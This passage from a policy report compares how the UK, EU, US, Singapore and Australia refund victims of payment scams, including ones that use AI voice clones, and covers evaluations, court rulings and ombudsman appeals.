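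Confirmed false claims, in which a customer invents a scam, are also rare. Firms reject 0.5% of claims by value and 0.2% by number for this reason. Suspected cases at 18 firms rose from about 1,500 a quarter before the rule to 2,600 afterwards, but all of the increase came from medium and large firms that had not signed the voluntary code. One firm said its own false claims had risen by 10% to 20%. A customer's first false claim is difficult to detect in five business days, so the true rate is probably higher than the confirmed rate. Consumer groups reply that firms can pause the deadline to investigate when they have real suspicions.

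### Whether the benefits exceed the costs

Frontier's central calculation counts the £73m fall in losses as the benefit and the firms' extra spending of £44m to £56m a year, mostly on detecting and preventing fraud, as the cost. It leaves out refunds because a refund only moves a loss from the victim to the firms. The firms' total refund bill did not change, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller total.

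| Step | £m a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in losses | 73 |
| Minus firms' extra costs | 44 to 56 |
| **Net benefit** | **17 to 29** |
| Plus an assumed fall in scams that victims have not yet reported | 18 |
| Minus the rise in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | 39 |
| **Net benefit after both adjustments** | **−4 to 8** |

Both adjustments are guesses. The £18m assumes scams that take longer to come to light fell as much as the others, although nobody has yet been able to measure them. The £39m assumes that international scam losses would not have grown at all without the rule, which is surely too harsh on the rule. Frontier leaves out the distress that victims avoided, the annoyance of delays to honest payments and any further displacement into crypto.

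The £73m is the larger uncertainty because it credits the rule with the entire fall. If fraud would otherwise have stayed at its 2023 level, the rule must have caused at least 60% of the fall to cover the lower cost estimate, or 77% to cover the higher one. The evidence does not establish either share. Frontier argues that its estimate is conservative because online payments and AI tools would have pushed fraud up without the rule. That is plausible, but Frontier could not quantify this effect.

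Victims do better in these figures than the economy as a whole. They gain about £73m a year, £39m from extra refunds and £34m from avoiding losses they would have had to bear themselves, while the firms pay the new costs.

### The rise in 2026

APP losses were £316m in the first half of 2026, over a fifth more than the £257.5m that UK Finance's *Moving fraud prevention upstream* gives for the same months of 2025. The 21% fall in Frontier's figures can still be right, because UK Finance dates each loss by when the bank closed the claim. If someone paid a fake investment firm in spring 2024 and the bank closed the claim in March 2026, UK Finance counts the loss in 2026 and Frontier counts it in 2024. Refundee, a company that handles claims for victims, found that investment scams took about 18 months on average to report.

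The delay before scams come to light explains much of the rise in losses in early 2025. PYMNTS's *Authorized Push Payment Fraud Losses in UK Rise 12%* (2025) reports that losses rose 12% in the first half of that year even though the number of cases fell 8%. Investment scam losses rose 55% to £97.7m, roughly what one would expect if large, old scams were being discovered.

Old investment scams explain less of the later rise in losses. Frontier Economics regrouped its own data by claim date and found that losses rose 20% between the second halves of 2023 and 2025. UK Finance's data rose 21% over the same period after Frontier removed investment scams. The two datasets agree, as Frontier points out, but old investment scams can't explain the rise in UK Finance's data because that figure excludes them. Purchase scams, which buyers usually notice quickly because nothing arrives, also reached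 a record in 2025, according to Payment Expert's *UK Finance* (2026).

The 2026 figures look even less like a backlog. Cases rose by 25% from the first half of 2025, while the average loss barely changed. A backlog of old investment scams should have raised the average.

These cases could still be compatible with the evaluation, which stops in 2025. Frontier's technical report ends its main comparison in September of that year, but the slides for a July webinar, Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026), end it in June. If the comparison ended in June, the 21% fall leaves out most of the summer peak. If it ended in September, victims of the latest scams may not have had a full six months to report them, which would make the fall look slightly too large.

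Fraud may therefore have dropped when the rule arrived and then started to grow again. UK Finance, whose members pay the refunds, credits the rule with better outcomes for victims but says that reimbursement is not stopping fraud. The rule could still be holding losses below what they would have been without it, particularly if AI has made scams easier to run. Testing that would require 2026 losses sorted by date of payment. Frontier's six-month window for payments made in June 2026 runs until the end of December, so nobody can yet repeat the measurement for the first half of 2026.

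## Refunds in the EU and the US, where consent to the payment decides

The woman in case A gets most of her £4,000 back because she lives in the UK, where a refund depends on whether someone deceived her. If she had sent a similar sum from a bank in Lyon or Chicago, the bank would probably owe her nothing. EU and US law make banks refund payments that the customer did not consent to. A clone of her son's voice deceived her, but she still consented to the payment by opening the app and sending the money herself.

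EU lawmakers have agreed on an exception for people tricked by criminals posing as their bank, and it will probably apply from autumn 2028. US federal law has no such exception, although New York is suing the company behind the payment service Zelle over scams of this kind.

### Unauthorised payments in the EU today

The EU's current rules come from its second Payment Services Directive, passed in 2015. When a customer reports a payment she did not authorise, her bank must refund it by the end of the next business day. She may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if a thief used her card or login details, and she bears all of it if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

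The directive was unclear about when a bank could cite a customer's gross negligence to refuse a refund. If it could do so immediately, the customer would go without her money until she won in court. The Court of Justice of the EU settled the point on 15 October 2026 in Tukowiecka, a Polish case with an invented name.

The Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026) describes a woman who was selling something on an online marketplace when a supposed buyer sent her a link to confirm the sale. The link led to a copy of her bank's website, where she typed in her login details. The criminal used them to transfer about €700 to his own account. She told her bank the next day, but it refused a refund, saying she had been grossly negligent with her details. EUR-Lex's *N.O. v PKO BP S.A* (2025) identifies the bank as PKO BP.

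She sued, and the Polish court asked the Court of Justice whether a bank could refuse for that reason. The Court ruled that it could not. A bank may withhold the immediate refund only if it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud and reports its grounds to the national authority. It can claim the money back later if it proves that the customer's gross negligence caused the loss. The Court reasoned that the duty to refund immediately would achieve little if customers had to sue to enforce it. Advocate General Rantos, an adviser to the Court, had reached the same conclusion in March, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-70/25* (2026).

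The Polish woman could still lose the €700 if PKO BP proves its case, but she should have the money while they argue. This helps other victims more if banks have to sue to recover a refund, because a bank will often let €700 go rather than sue. A bank that could debit the account again would lose very little by refunding first.

Customers have up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, but they still have to report it quickly once they know about it. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-665/23* (2025) denies a refund to a card user who knew about the payment and delayed reporting it deliberately or through gross negligence, even if the report arrived within the 13 months.

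None of this helps the mother in Lyon, because she made the transfer herself. Her best chance of a refund under present law is the name check that euro-area banks have had to run since October 2025, which compares the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account. A bank that fails to run the check properly must refund a transfer that goes wrong as a result. But if the fraudster gave her the account holder's real name, the check would show a match. If her bank warned her of a mismatch and she paid anyway, the bank met its obligation.

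### A refund when the criminal poses as the bank

The EU payments regulation will replace the directive's refund rules. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, adopted it on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. *Comissão do PE aprova reembolso por burlas e levantamento de dinheiro* (Executive Digest, 2026) reports that a European Parliament committee approved it on 1 December.

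The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that Parliament has listed the final vote for 14 December. If Parliament approves it, the regulation enters into force 20 days after official publication, and most of it applies 21 months later. If it is published in January 2027, the new refund right would apply from October or November 2028.

Article 59 of the agreed text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), requires a bank to refund the full amount to a consumer whom a criminal manipulated into paying by impersonating the bank through communication channels attributed to it. To get the refund, she must tell the bank and report the fraud to the police without undue delay after she realises what happened.

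Under Article 59, the bank has 15 business days to refund a consumer or justify a refusal, starting when it has both her notice and the police report. A British bank normally has five business days and can't require the victim to get a police report first. But Article 59 has no maximum refund and no excess. A consumer who lost €200,000 to a fake bank call would be entitled to all of it, whereas the UK scheme caps refunds at £85,000.

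The bank can refuse a refund if the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, and it has the burden of proving this. But to refuse at first, it needs only "objectively justified reasons to suspect" one of the two. The burden of proof therefore mainly helps customers who take the refusal to a dispute body or a court, and many won't do that.

The bank must invite a customer to explain what happened before it concludes that she was grossly negligent, and it can't treat her silence alone as proof against her. The preamble gives voice call recordings as an example of evidence that customers cannot reasonably be expected to have. This helps customers who believe the caller used a cloned voice, since they can rarely prove it.

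The victim's bank bears the whole refund unless it can show that another firm was responsible, whereas in Britain the receiving bank automatically pays half.

### Why the son's voice does not count

Article 59 does not cover fraud by criminals who pose as relatives, police officers or investment advisers. The preamble to the regulation gives two reasons for not granting a general refund right: the cost to payment firms, and the risk that customers would take less care. It adds that firms have more means than consumers to stop criminals imitating bank channels. That is a fair reason to start with fake bank calls, because a bank can act against misuse of its phone number but not against misuse of a relative's voice.

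That is a weaker reason to exclude payments that customers were tricked into making. A bank can notice that a customer is sending an unusually large sum to an account she has never paid before, whatever story the criminal told her, and the UK scheme relies on banks doing so. The worry that refunds make customers careless is also unproven, at least on the British evidence. The excluded scams continue. Portuguese police warned in November 2026 that takeovers of WhatsApp accounts, which criminals use to ask victims' families for money, had nearly tripled since September.

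The mother in Lyon does have one argument under the preamble, which directs courts to consider the conditions in which a customer consented, because a person may have authorised a payment on "manipulated premises affecting the integrity of the consent". Her lawyer could argue that consent obtained with a forged voice was never real consent, so the payment was unauthorised and refundable. But Article 59 describes payments made under exactly that kind of manipulation as "authorised", and it would hardly be needed if deception alone made a payment unauthorised.

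National governments might be able to extend this protection to victims of family impersonation. Article 107 lets them offer more generous refunds for authorised transfers, but it refers back to the articles on failed name checks and bank impersonation, so it may allow only better terms for the victims those articles already protect. The European Commission does not have to review the scope of Article 59 until seven years after the regulation enters into force.

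### When the voice claims to be the bank

In another version of the story, the cloned voice is that of the adviser who has handled the Lyon customer's account for years. The caller tells her that criminals are emptying her account and that she must move €4,000 to a "safe" one. Her phone displays the bank's real number. She pays, then discovers the fraud and reports it to the bank and the police the same evening. Under Article 59, the bank must refund the €4,000 unless it proves that she was grossly negligent.

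If the same voice calls from an unknown mobile number, her claim is much weaker. The criminal has imitated a person at the bank, but Article 59 also requires him to have used a channel attributed to the bank, and the preamble's examples are its email address, telephone number, website and mobile app. A crude robotic voice calling from the bank's own number therefore fits the rule better than a perfect clone calling from an unknown number. She could argue that the adviser's voice is itself a channel, though that is an unusual reading of "channel".

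The regulation could also stop the payment before it leaves the account. If a customer raises her transfer limit remotely, the increase takes effect after four hours unless she has opted out of the delay. In case A, the real son rang an hour after the payment. If his mother's limit had been €1,000, she would have heard from him three hours before the increase took effect.

### If the banks did not check the payment

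Article 83 could also help the mother who paid for her "son". It requires the sending bank to monitor each payment for signs of fraud before it goes out, and the receiving bank to do the same before it releases the money. If the sending bank can't show the customer that both banks did this, it must refund her, whatever the type of deception and even if she was careless. She loses this right only if she committed fraud herself.

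The weakness is that a bank can monitor a payment and still miss the scam. If both banks ran the €4,000 through their software and it raised no alarm, they have arguably done what the article requires. Much will depend on the detailed standards that the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, has to draft, and on whether courts accept a log entry as proof.

### What online platforms would owe the banks

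The regulation also gives banks a claim against online platforms. EU law already protects a service that stores users' content from liability for illegal material, provided it doesn't know about the material and removes it quickly once it does. Under Article 78, a service that loses this protection must compensate a bank for refunds resulting from that material, whether the payment was unauthorised or the customer made it because of bank impersonation.

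Suppose a bank reports a fake copy of its website to the company hosting it, and the company leaves the page up for a week. During that week a customer enters her details and loses €5,000. The bank refunds her and can then recover the €5,000 from the host. She has no direct claim against the host under this article.

Article 78 would not help in case A. The criminal may have taken the son's voice from a video on a social network, but the video was legal, and the bank has paid no refund that it could recover. The article also does not cover telephone companies. They must take measures against faked caller numbers, but a bank that wants money from them has to rely on national law.

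### A step back for people whose details are stolen

For unauthorised payments, the coming regulation is in one respect worse for customers than the Tukowiecka judgment. Article 56 keeps the next-day refund but lets a bank delay it for up to 15 business days if it has objective reasons to suspect gross negligence. The bank can then refuse, and the customer has to complain or sue, which is what the Court objected to. The right to a refund before any dispute over negligence is settled, which a Polish seller won in that case, will therefore last only until the regulation applies, about two years after the judgment.

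Other changes favour customers. They will have 18 months to report an unauthorised payment, up from 13. The text also states that a payment is not authorised if a third party made it with fraudulently obtained login details. The preamble defines gross negligence as "a significant degree of carelessness" and gives the example of leaving a PIN openly beside the card.

### Regulation E in the United States

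The main American protection is Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates from the consumer's account without actual authority, and from which the consumer receives no benefit. A transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave that person the means of access, such as a card or a code. This exception also matters to people who give their card to an AI agent.

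That exclusion does not apply to a customer who is tricked into reading out a passcode to a caller, because the official commentary on the regulation treats a transfer as unauthorised when the thief obtained the card or code through fraud or robbery. In a 2021 example from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, a caller pretends to work for the customer's bank and talks her into revealing a confirmation code. The transfer the caller then makes is unauthorised.

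American customers are better protected than Europeans when they have been careless. The commentary bars banks from using a customer's negligence to increase her share of the loss, even if she wrote her PIN on her card. If she reports a stolen code within two business days of learning of the theft, she bears at most $50. If she takes longer, her share can rise to $500, and if she leaves an unauthorised payment on her statement unreported for more than 60 days, she can lose whatever the thief takes after that.

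The bank has ten business days to investigate. In most cases it can take up to 45 days, but only if it provisionally credits her account, which gives her much the same advantage as the Court gave Polish customers.

Regulation E does not entitle a customer to a refund for a transfer she makes herself, even if she was deceived. It defines an unauthorized transfer as one initiated by someone other than the consumer. A woman in Chicago who sends $4,000 to a scammer using an AI clone of her son's voice has no federal right to a refund from her bank.

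### The fight over Zelle

Many American scam victims pay through Zelle, a service in banking apps that moves money between accounts at different banks. Seven large banks own its operator, Early Warning Services, so the network's owners also decide many of the refund claims over Zelle payments.

The CFPB sued the operator and three of the owner banks, then dropped the case permanently in March 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, filed a similar suit that August, alleging that Zelle lacked critical safety features. Her case moved to federal court, which sent it back to state court in February 2026 (Hill, 2026).

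On 20 July 2026 Justice Phaedra Perry-Bond refused to dismiss most of the New York attorney general's suit against Zelle over fraud. Insurance Journal's *Judge Says Zelle Must Face New York AG's Suit Over 'Rampant' Fraud* (2026) reports that the alleged thefts total more than $1 billion and that Zelle will appeal.

According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), James claims that the operator knew criminals were exploiting the network, failed to adopt available safeguards and still advertised it as safe. She does not argue that the victims' payments were unauthorised. Her claims rest on New York's laws against fraud and deceptive business practices, which avoids the gap in Regulation E. The judge had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, so she decided only that the case can continue. If James wins, the court could order compensation, but that is probably years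 away and would do little for someone who lost money recently.

Zelle's operator says fraud and scams make up 0.02% of the service's transactions (Payment Expert, 2026). Even if that is correct, there could still be many victims, since customers sent about $1 trillion through Zelle in 2024 and 0.02% of that value would be $200m. Zelle also argues that guaranteed payouts would encourage more scams. British evidence gives this little support so far, since losses there fell in the first year of mandatory refunds, although they have since risen.

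Since 2023, Zelle's own network rules have required member banks to repay some victims of impostor scams, but Zelle has not published the full criteria. A customer who paid a fake bank employee may well get her money back under these rules, but it is less clear whether a mother who paid someone posing as her son would.

Congress has not extended Regulation E's protection to people whom criminals trick into paying. A 2024 bill, the Protecting Consumers From Payment Scams Act, would have done so, but it never passed. PYMNTS's *Banks Gain New Fraud Tools as House Panel Advances Payments Bills* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a package of bills on 30 June 2026 to give banks more flexibility in fighting payments fraud. Members disagreed over whether federal standards should replace state ones, which could matter to victims because New York's case depends entirely on state law.

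### Which facts change the outcome

The table shows how these rules apply to versions of case A in which the victim reported at once, both banks monitored the payment and the name check worked.

| What happens | EU now | EU from about autumn 2028 | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Son" calls and she sends the money | No refund right | No refund right | No refund right |
| "Bank" calls from its real number and she sends the money | No refund right | Full refund within 15 business days, unless grossly negligent | No federal right, but Zelle's rules may help |
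| "Bank" calls from an unknown number and she sends the money | No refund right | Doubtful | No federal right, but Zelle's rules may help |
| Either caller gets her login details or code, and the criminal sends the money | Refund by the next business day; the bank may claim it back for gross negligence | The same, but the bank may hold the refund for 15 business days and then refuse | Refund, less up to $50, even if she was careless |

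The table omits the quality of the fake because it never decides whether a refund right exists. In the EU it can matter later, if the bank alleges gross negligence. The preamble to the new regulation lists the "innovativeness and complexity of the fraud", the bank's warnings and any earlier losses to the same type of scam as circumstances to consider. The list does not bind courts, but a customer who believed an excellent clone of her adviser should find it easier to defend herself than a customer who believed a poor clone. In the US the quality of the fake does not affect the refund either, because carelessness does not reduce a refund for an unauthorised transfer.

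Criminals can also use AI to deceive the bank instead of the customer. If a criminal clones a customer's voice and persuades her bank's telephone staff to move €4,000, she has not consented to the payment, so the EU rules on unauthorised payments protect her. An American customer might need to rely on state law, because Regulation E excludes some transfers that banks make after a telephone conversation.

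The hardest cases are those in which the customer and the criminal each carry out part of the payment. A caller posing as the bank might log in with stolen details and set up a transfer, then tell the customer she can cancel it by tapping "approve" in her app. She would have a good argument in both the EU and the US that the payment was unauthorised, because the criminal initiated it and she never meant to pay anyone. The bank may answer that she approved it. She may not know who entered the payment, so she should ask the bank which device it came from.

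## Schemes that pay only when a firm failed in a duty: Singapore and Australia

A British bank normally has to refund a tricked customer even if it did nothing wrong. In Singapore and Australia, victims get compensation only if a firm broke a duty to guard against scams. Singapore's scheme began in December 2024 and covers only payments that the criminal makes. Australia's will also cover payments that criminals trick victims into making, but most of its duties start on 31 March 2027, so it has not compensated anyone yet.

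### Who bears the loss in Singapore

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework covers phishing, in which a criminal poses as a legitimate organisation to get someone's account details. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, wrote it with the telecoms regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024) reports that the two regulators issued it as guidelines and "expect" firms to bear losses that result from a breach of duty. A victim therefore probably relies more on pressure from regulators than on a right enforceable in court.

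The scheme applies to mobile operators and to banks and payment firms that issued a "protected account", according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Shared Responsibility Framework for FIs, Telcos, and consumers for phishing scams* (2024). A protected account is broadly one that individuals or sole traders use for electronic payments. An earlier industry plan covered only financial firms. The Asian Banker's *MAS and IMDA consult on shared framework against phishing* explains that the regulators added mobile operators because banks use text messages as an official channel, which makes a fake text in a bank's name especially convincing.

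The 2024 guidelines require banks to block high-risk activity for 12 hours after someone activates a digital token, the app feature that approves payments. Banks must also send real-time alerts about outgoing payments and offer a way to report fraud and freeze an account at any hour. Reed Smith's *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams* (2024) notes that, after the public consultation, the regulators added a duty to monitor for fraud. Mobile operators must block texts that carry a sender's name unless they come through an authorised intermediary, and must filter out texts with known malicious links.

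Most of these duties leave a record that the customer can check. If her statement shows a S$5,000 transfer and her phone shows no alert, she already has much of the evidence for her claim. Fraud monitoring is harder for her to check because it happens inside the bank.

The regulators call the order in which losses fall a waterfall. Mothership's *S'pore banks & telcos may have to share losses of scams* (2023) describes the proposed order. The bank comes first and bears the full loss if it failed in a duty. If the bank met its duties but the mobile operator did not, the operator bears the full loss. If both met their duties, the customer does. Despite the scheme's name, the loss is never split. A bank that failed to send an alert bears the full loss even if the operator also let the fake text through.

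### Cloned voices and the Singapore rules

Case A falls outside the scheme. IMDA's *Shared Responsibility Framework for Phishing Scams* (2023) limits the scheme to "unauthorised transactions arising from phishing scams", and the woman made the payment herself. The criminal also posed as her son, whereas Deloitte describes the scheme as covering scams that impersonate legitimate entities.

The scheme might not cover her either if a caller used a cloned voice to pose as her bank. Deloitte notes that it excludes malware and non-digital scams, and reading her passcode to a caller probably counts as non-digital, even if a computer generated the voice. The scheme appears to be meant for phishing such as a faked video of a bank's chief executive that sends viewers to a copy of the bank's login page, where the criminal collects the details needed to empty their accounts. Even then, the victims would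 get nothing from the scheme if the bank and the mobile operator had met their duties.

### What Australian firms will have to do

Australia's *Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025* defines a scam more broadly, including attempts to deceive someone into "performing an action using the regulated service", such as making a bank transfer, or into helping another person do so. The definition is based on deception and the harm it would cause, so a cloned voice counts just as a human impostor does. The Act also protects businesses with fewer than 100 employees and a turnover under A$10m, while the British scheme's limit is ten staff.

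An agent error like case B falls outside the definition because it involves no scammer. If a fake shop fools an agent, the agent's owner faces the same difficulty as in Britain, though she could argue that the criminal made an "indirect" attempt to engage her. Her argument is stronger if the criminal posed as a bank, because the Act treats impersonating a regulated firm as deception in itself.

The Australian government designated banks, telecoms companies and some digital platforms as the first sectors on 28 May 2026 (Treasury, 2026). Under the draft rules, the scheme covered a platform only if it had an average of at least 200,000 monthly Australian users and worldwide group revenue above $1 billion, according to Treasury's *Guide to Scams Prevention Framework rules and sector codes consultation* (2026). ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework* lists the Australian Securities and Investments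 Commission (ASIC) as the regulator for banks, the communications regulator for telecoms companies and the competition regulator for platforms.

Firms must have anti-scam policies, report what they learn about scams, and take "reasonable steps" to prevent, detect and disrupt them. That phrase could mean almost anything, so the Act tells courts to look first at whether the firm followed the detailed code for its sector. The draft codes would require:

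- banks to verify customers' identities, act on high-risk payments before the money leaves, and try to recall payments
- platforms to verify advertisers and check advertisements before publishing them
- telecoms companies to make extra checks before they let customers send bulk texts or use Australian numbers from overseas

A firm with reasonable grounds to suspect a scam has 28 days to investigate, which is far too long to save the woman's £4,000. But the Act also requires the firm to disrupt the suspected scam within a reasonable time, and protects it from lawsuits over proportionate blocks made in good faith during those 28 days. This protection gives a bank that worries about angry customers less reason to let a suspicious payment through.

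The law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026) puts the penalties at up to A$50m per contravention. A big company could face more, because a court can impose three times the benefit the company gained from the breach, or 30% of its turnover over the relevant period if the court can't work out the benefit. For breaches of a sector code, or of the duties on policies and reporting, the A$50m falls to A$10m and the 30% to 10%. The penalties go to the government, so a victim needs a separate claim for compensation.

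### How an Australian victim would claim

She would start by complaining to a firm involved in the scam, such as her bank. Each regulated firm she complains to must give her a signed statement on whether it met its duties. If she is dissatisfied, she can go to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, the country's free ombudsman for financial disputes, which will hear cases under the framework from 31 March 2027. She can also sue for damages within six years, or let a regulator sue on her behalf.

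The statement of compliance gives her the firm's written position on its own conduct, which British victims don't get. Its value is limited because the Act treats it as evidence of the firm's position, and a firm that has done badly may not know it or may describe its conduct generously.

Treasury's *Internal Dispute Resolution under the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026) proposed two rules to make claims simpler. Firms would automatically refund verified losses below A$3,000, because an investigation could cost more than the loss. For larger losses, the firms that broke a duty would split the cost equally, and the victim would get nothing if no firm had broken one. Firms could agree on different shares in exceptional cases.

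The proposal assigns no share of liability to firms outside the three sectors. If a victim sends money through her bank to a crypto exchange, and the bank fails to act on an obvious warning sign, the bank can't reduce its share by blaming the exchange. Treasury reasons that any share assigned to an unregulated firm would in practice fall on the victim.

Courts would divide the loss differently. The Act limits each firm's liability to the share of the loss that the court considers just, and excludes any part caused by the victim's own carelessness. Suppose a court finds the victim's bank 50% responsible, the receiving bank 30% and the victim 20%. On a loss of A$8,000, she could recover A$4,000 from her own bank and A$2,400 from the other. If she sues only her own bank, she has to bring another case to recover the A$2,400.

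### What applies in December 2026

The Act, the designation of the three sectors and the ombudsman's authority to hear scam disputes are in force. Firms in those sectors have had to join the ombudsman scheme since 1 September. Their duties to customers have not started, and the reporting duty needs further rules, which the government expects to take effect by the end of 2027.

The compensation rules are not fully settled, despite the start date. The government's first rules, in the Federal Register of Legislation's *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework) Rules 2026* (2026), date from 31 August and contain definitions and exceptions, but no section on automatic refunds, the equal split or statements of compliance. Firms don't have to issue statements of compliance until rules set out what the statements must contain.

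Mallesons' *Countdown to the SPF* (2026) predicted that the final codes and rules would come out in the second half of the year, but no final code seems to have appeared by early December. Under the draft, the provisions common to all sectors would start on 31 March 2027 or the day after registration, whichever is later, so a delay could push back when victims benefit.

Australian victims who complain today must rely on older rules. Clayton Utz's *Navigating the Draft SPF Code* (2026) notes that since 12 March 2026 the ombudsman has been able to order the receiving bank to pay compensation as well, judging that bank by "good industry practice".

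### Case A under three sets of rules

The Business Council of Australia's submission *Scams Prevention Framework* (2026) equates the British cap of £85,000 with about A$170,000. At that rate the woman's £4,000 is A$8,000. The table assumes that she takes reasonable care, pays an account in her own country and reports at once, and that Australia adopts Treasury's proposals.

| What happens | UK | Singapore | Australia from 2027 |
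|---|---|---|---|
| "Son" calls, she pays, no firm broke a duty | £3,900 to £4,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| "Son" calls, she pays, her bank broke a duty | £3,900 to £4,000 | Nothing | A$8,000 from her bank |
| "Son" calls, she pays, both banks broke a duty | £3,900 to £4,000 | Nothing | A$4,000 from each bank |
| Fake bank text leads to a fake login page, the criminal pays, her bank broke a duty | Refund likely under the rules on unauthorised payments | Full loss from her bank | A$8,000 from her bank |

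An Australian victim would probably also wait longer than the five business days normal in Britain. An earlier draft gave firms 30 days to offer a remedy or a statement of compliance, and the Business Council thought that might be too short for complex complaints.

Australia's scheme could help some victims whom the British scheme excludes, such as a woman who sends money abroad or buys cryptocurrency because a cloned voice persuaded her. Under the Australian definition, the test is whether the scammer deceived her into using a regulated service. She used her bank to make the payment, so she could claim if the bank failed in its duties.

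### Proving a failure inside a firm

The argument for these schemes is that firms should pay for scams they could have prevented. Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director at the Monetary Authority of Singapore, said in Fintech News Singapore's *FIs and Telcos May Have to Bear Full Loss for Phishing Scams* (2023) that payouts for breaches encourage everyone involved, including customers, to be vigilant. Australia's scheme also gives phone companies and platforms a financial reason to stop scams, which the British refund rule does not. In its *Impact Analysis* (2024), Treasury expected the benefits to exceed the costs.

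Martin, in *Australia's scam crackdown just got mandatory*, reports that the banking industry wants compensation tied to actual breaches, and that customer-owned banks fear criminals will exploit automatic refunds. In Britain, however, confirmed false claims have been rare.

Australian consumer groups say the design puts too much work on victims. In Consumer Action Law Centre's *Joint Consumer Submission* (2026), twelve organisations warn that victims may have to repeat their story to several companies and "piece together evidence across different services". They want one firm, such as the bank, to run the whole complaint, and they want automatic refunds up to at least A$10,000. With such refunds, the woman in case A could get her A$8,000 back without anyone having to establish a breach.

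This seems the stronger argument, at least for ordinary losses. The woman in case A knows what the caller said and when she paid, but not whether her bank's software flagged the payment or whether the receiving bank had already had complaints about the account. If a firm broke a duty in half of all such scams, and victims could prove it in half of those cases, three victims in four would get nothing. The Business Council wants firms to be free to withhold unnecessary details of their scam controls in case criminals use them, which would make the evidence harder to see. That risk is real, but showing the records only to the ombudsman would avoid most of it.

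The ombudsman reduces the problem because firms must cooperate with it or face penalties, so a victim who takes her complaint there doesn't have to find the bank's records herself. But she must first reject the bank's answer, and a signed statement that the bank met all its duties may persuade many people to give up.

The groups' submission describes a farming couple in their eighties, whom it calls Neville and Lillian, who phoned a number in a fake Microsoft pop-up. Scammers took control of their computer and stole around A$100,000 in more than 100 transactions over 48 hours. The couple's bank stepped in only after a receiving bank raised the alarm, and it recovered A$11.20. The ombudsman, which decided the case without the new duties, still found in the bank's favour. The submission doesn't give the ombudsman's reasons. The draft code includes a specific duty to act on high-risk transactions,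 which should make a similar claim easier to win.

Regulators can already prove some failures. Financier Worldwide's *Australia's world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation* (2026) reports that ASIC secured an A$35m penalty from a retail bank over its scam prevention before the new duties had started. A regulator with legal powers to demand documents is much better placed to prove a failure than a customer who has lost A$8,000.

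Australia has no compensation results to compare with the British figures. Reported scam losses rose 8% to nearly A$2.2 billion in 2025, according to the consumer groups, and *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework* (Martin, 2026) reports that the ombudsman received 6,706 scam complaints in the year to June 2026, up 12%. Once the duties start, the number of successful complaints will be hard to interpret without knowing how many victims never complained. A low payout total in Singapore would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that firms are meeting their duties or that the scheme excludes most of the scams people fall for.

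## When the bank refuses: ombudsmen and free appeals

British and Australian customers whose bank refuses a refund can take the dispute to an ombudsman, who can order the bank to pay. Americans have no equivalent. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) forwards complaints to banks but does not decide them. Customers can also sue, but English law offers little protection to people who sent the money themselves. The Financial Ombudsman Service is therefore often the only realistic chance of a refund for a British victim outside the refund scheme.

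### From refusal to binding award

Suppose the bank in case A refuses the woman's £4,000 claim because she ignored a specific warning. Before she can go to the ombudsman, she must make a formal complaint to the bank, separate from her claim. Firms get eight weeks to answer most complaints, but the Financial Ombudsman Service's *How to complain* gives them only 15 days for complaints about fraud, scams and bank transfers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) counts these as business days and expects a firm that needs longer to explain why. The complaint alone can get the refusal reversed. One consumer organisation told Frontier Economics about a case in which another department of the same bank overturned the refusal.

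If the bank refused her claim after five business days and took all 15 to answer her complaint, she could go to the ombudsman four weeks after reporting the scam. If the bank took the full 35 business days to decide the claim, she would wait ten weeks.

She then has six months from the date of the bank's final response. She must also normally complain within six years of the problem or three years of when she knew she had cause to complain, whichever is later. The refund scheme allows only 13 months, so someone who discovers a romance scam two years after the last payment has missed its deadline but can still complain that the bank should have stepped in.

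An investigator looks at the evidence from both sides and proposes an outcome. If either side disagrees, an ombudsman makes the final decision. If the customer accepts that decision, the bank must comply with it. A customer who rejects it can still go to court.

The Financial Ombudsman Service can award up to £455,000 on complaints it receives from 1 April 2026 if the firm's failure happened on or after 1 April 2019, and up to £205,000 if it happened earlier. The refund scheme pays at most £85,000, so a victim who lost £200,000 could take the maximum refund and ask the ombudsman for the rest, although she would need to show that the bank had treated her unfairly. The ombudsman can also add interest and compensation for distress.

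### What counts as fair

By law, an ombudsman must decide what is "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of the case" (quoted by HM Treasury). Ombudsmen take account of the law, regulators' rules, industry codes and good practice at the time, so a bank can comply with the refund scheme and still lose. Some firms complained to Frontier Economics that the ombudsman had overturned refusals to refund money sent to crypto exchanges, although they believed the scheme excluded such claims.

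In a typical complaint about an authorised payment, the ombudsman asks whether the payment looked unusual enough that the bank should have questioned it, and whether questioning it would have stopped the scam. If both are true, the bank normally has to pay. The ombudsman can reduce the award if the customer was also careless, which a bank applying the refund scheme cannot do.

If the cloned voice had asked the woman to send £4,000 to Spain, which the scheme doesn't cover, the ombudsman might still decide that the bank should have phoned her, because it was her first payment abroad, late in the evening and much larger than her usual transfers. If he also found that she had been careless and split the blame equally, she would get £2,000 plus any interest.

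### How many people complain and how many win

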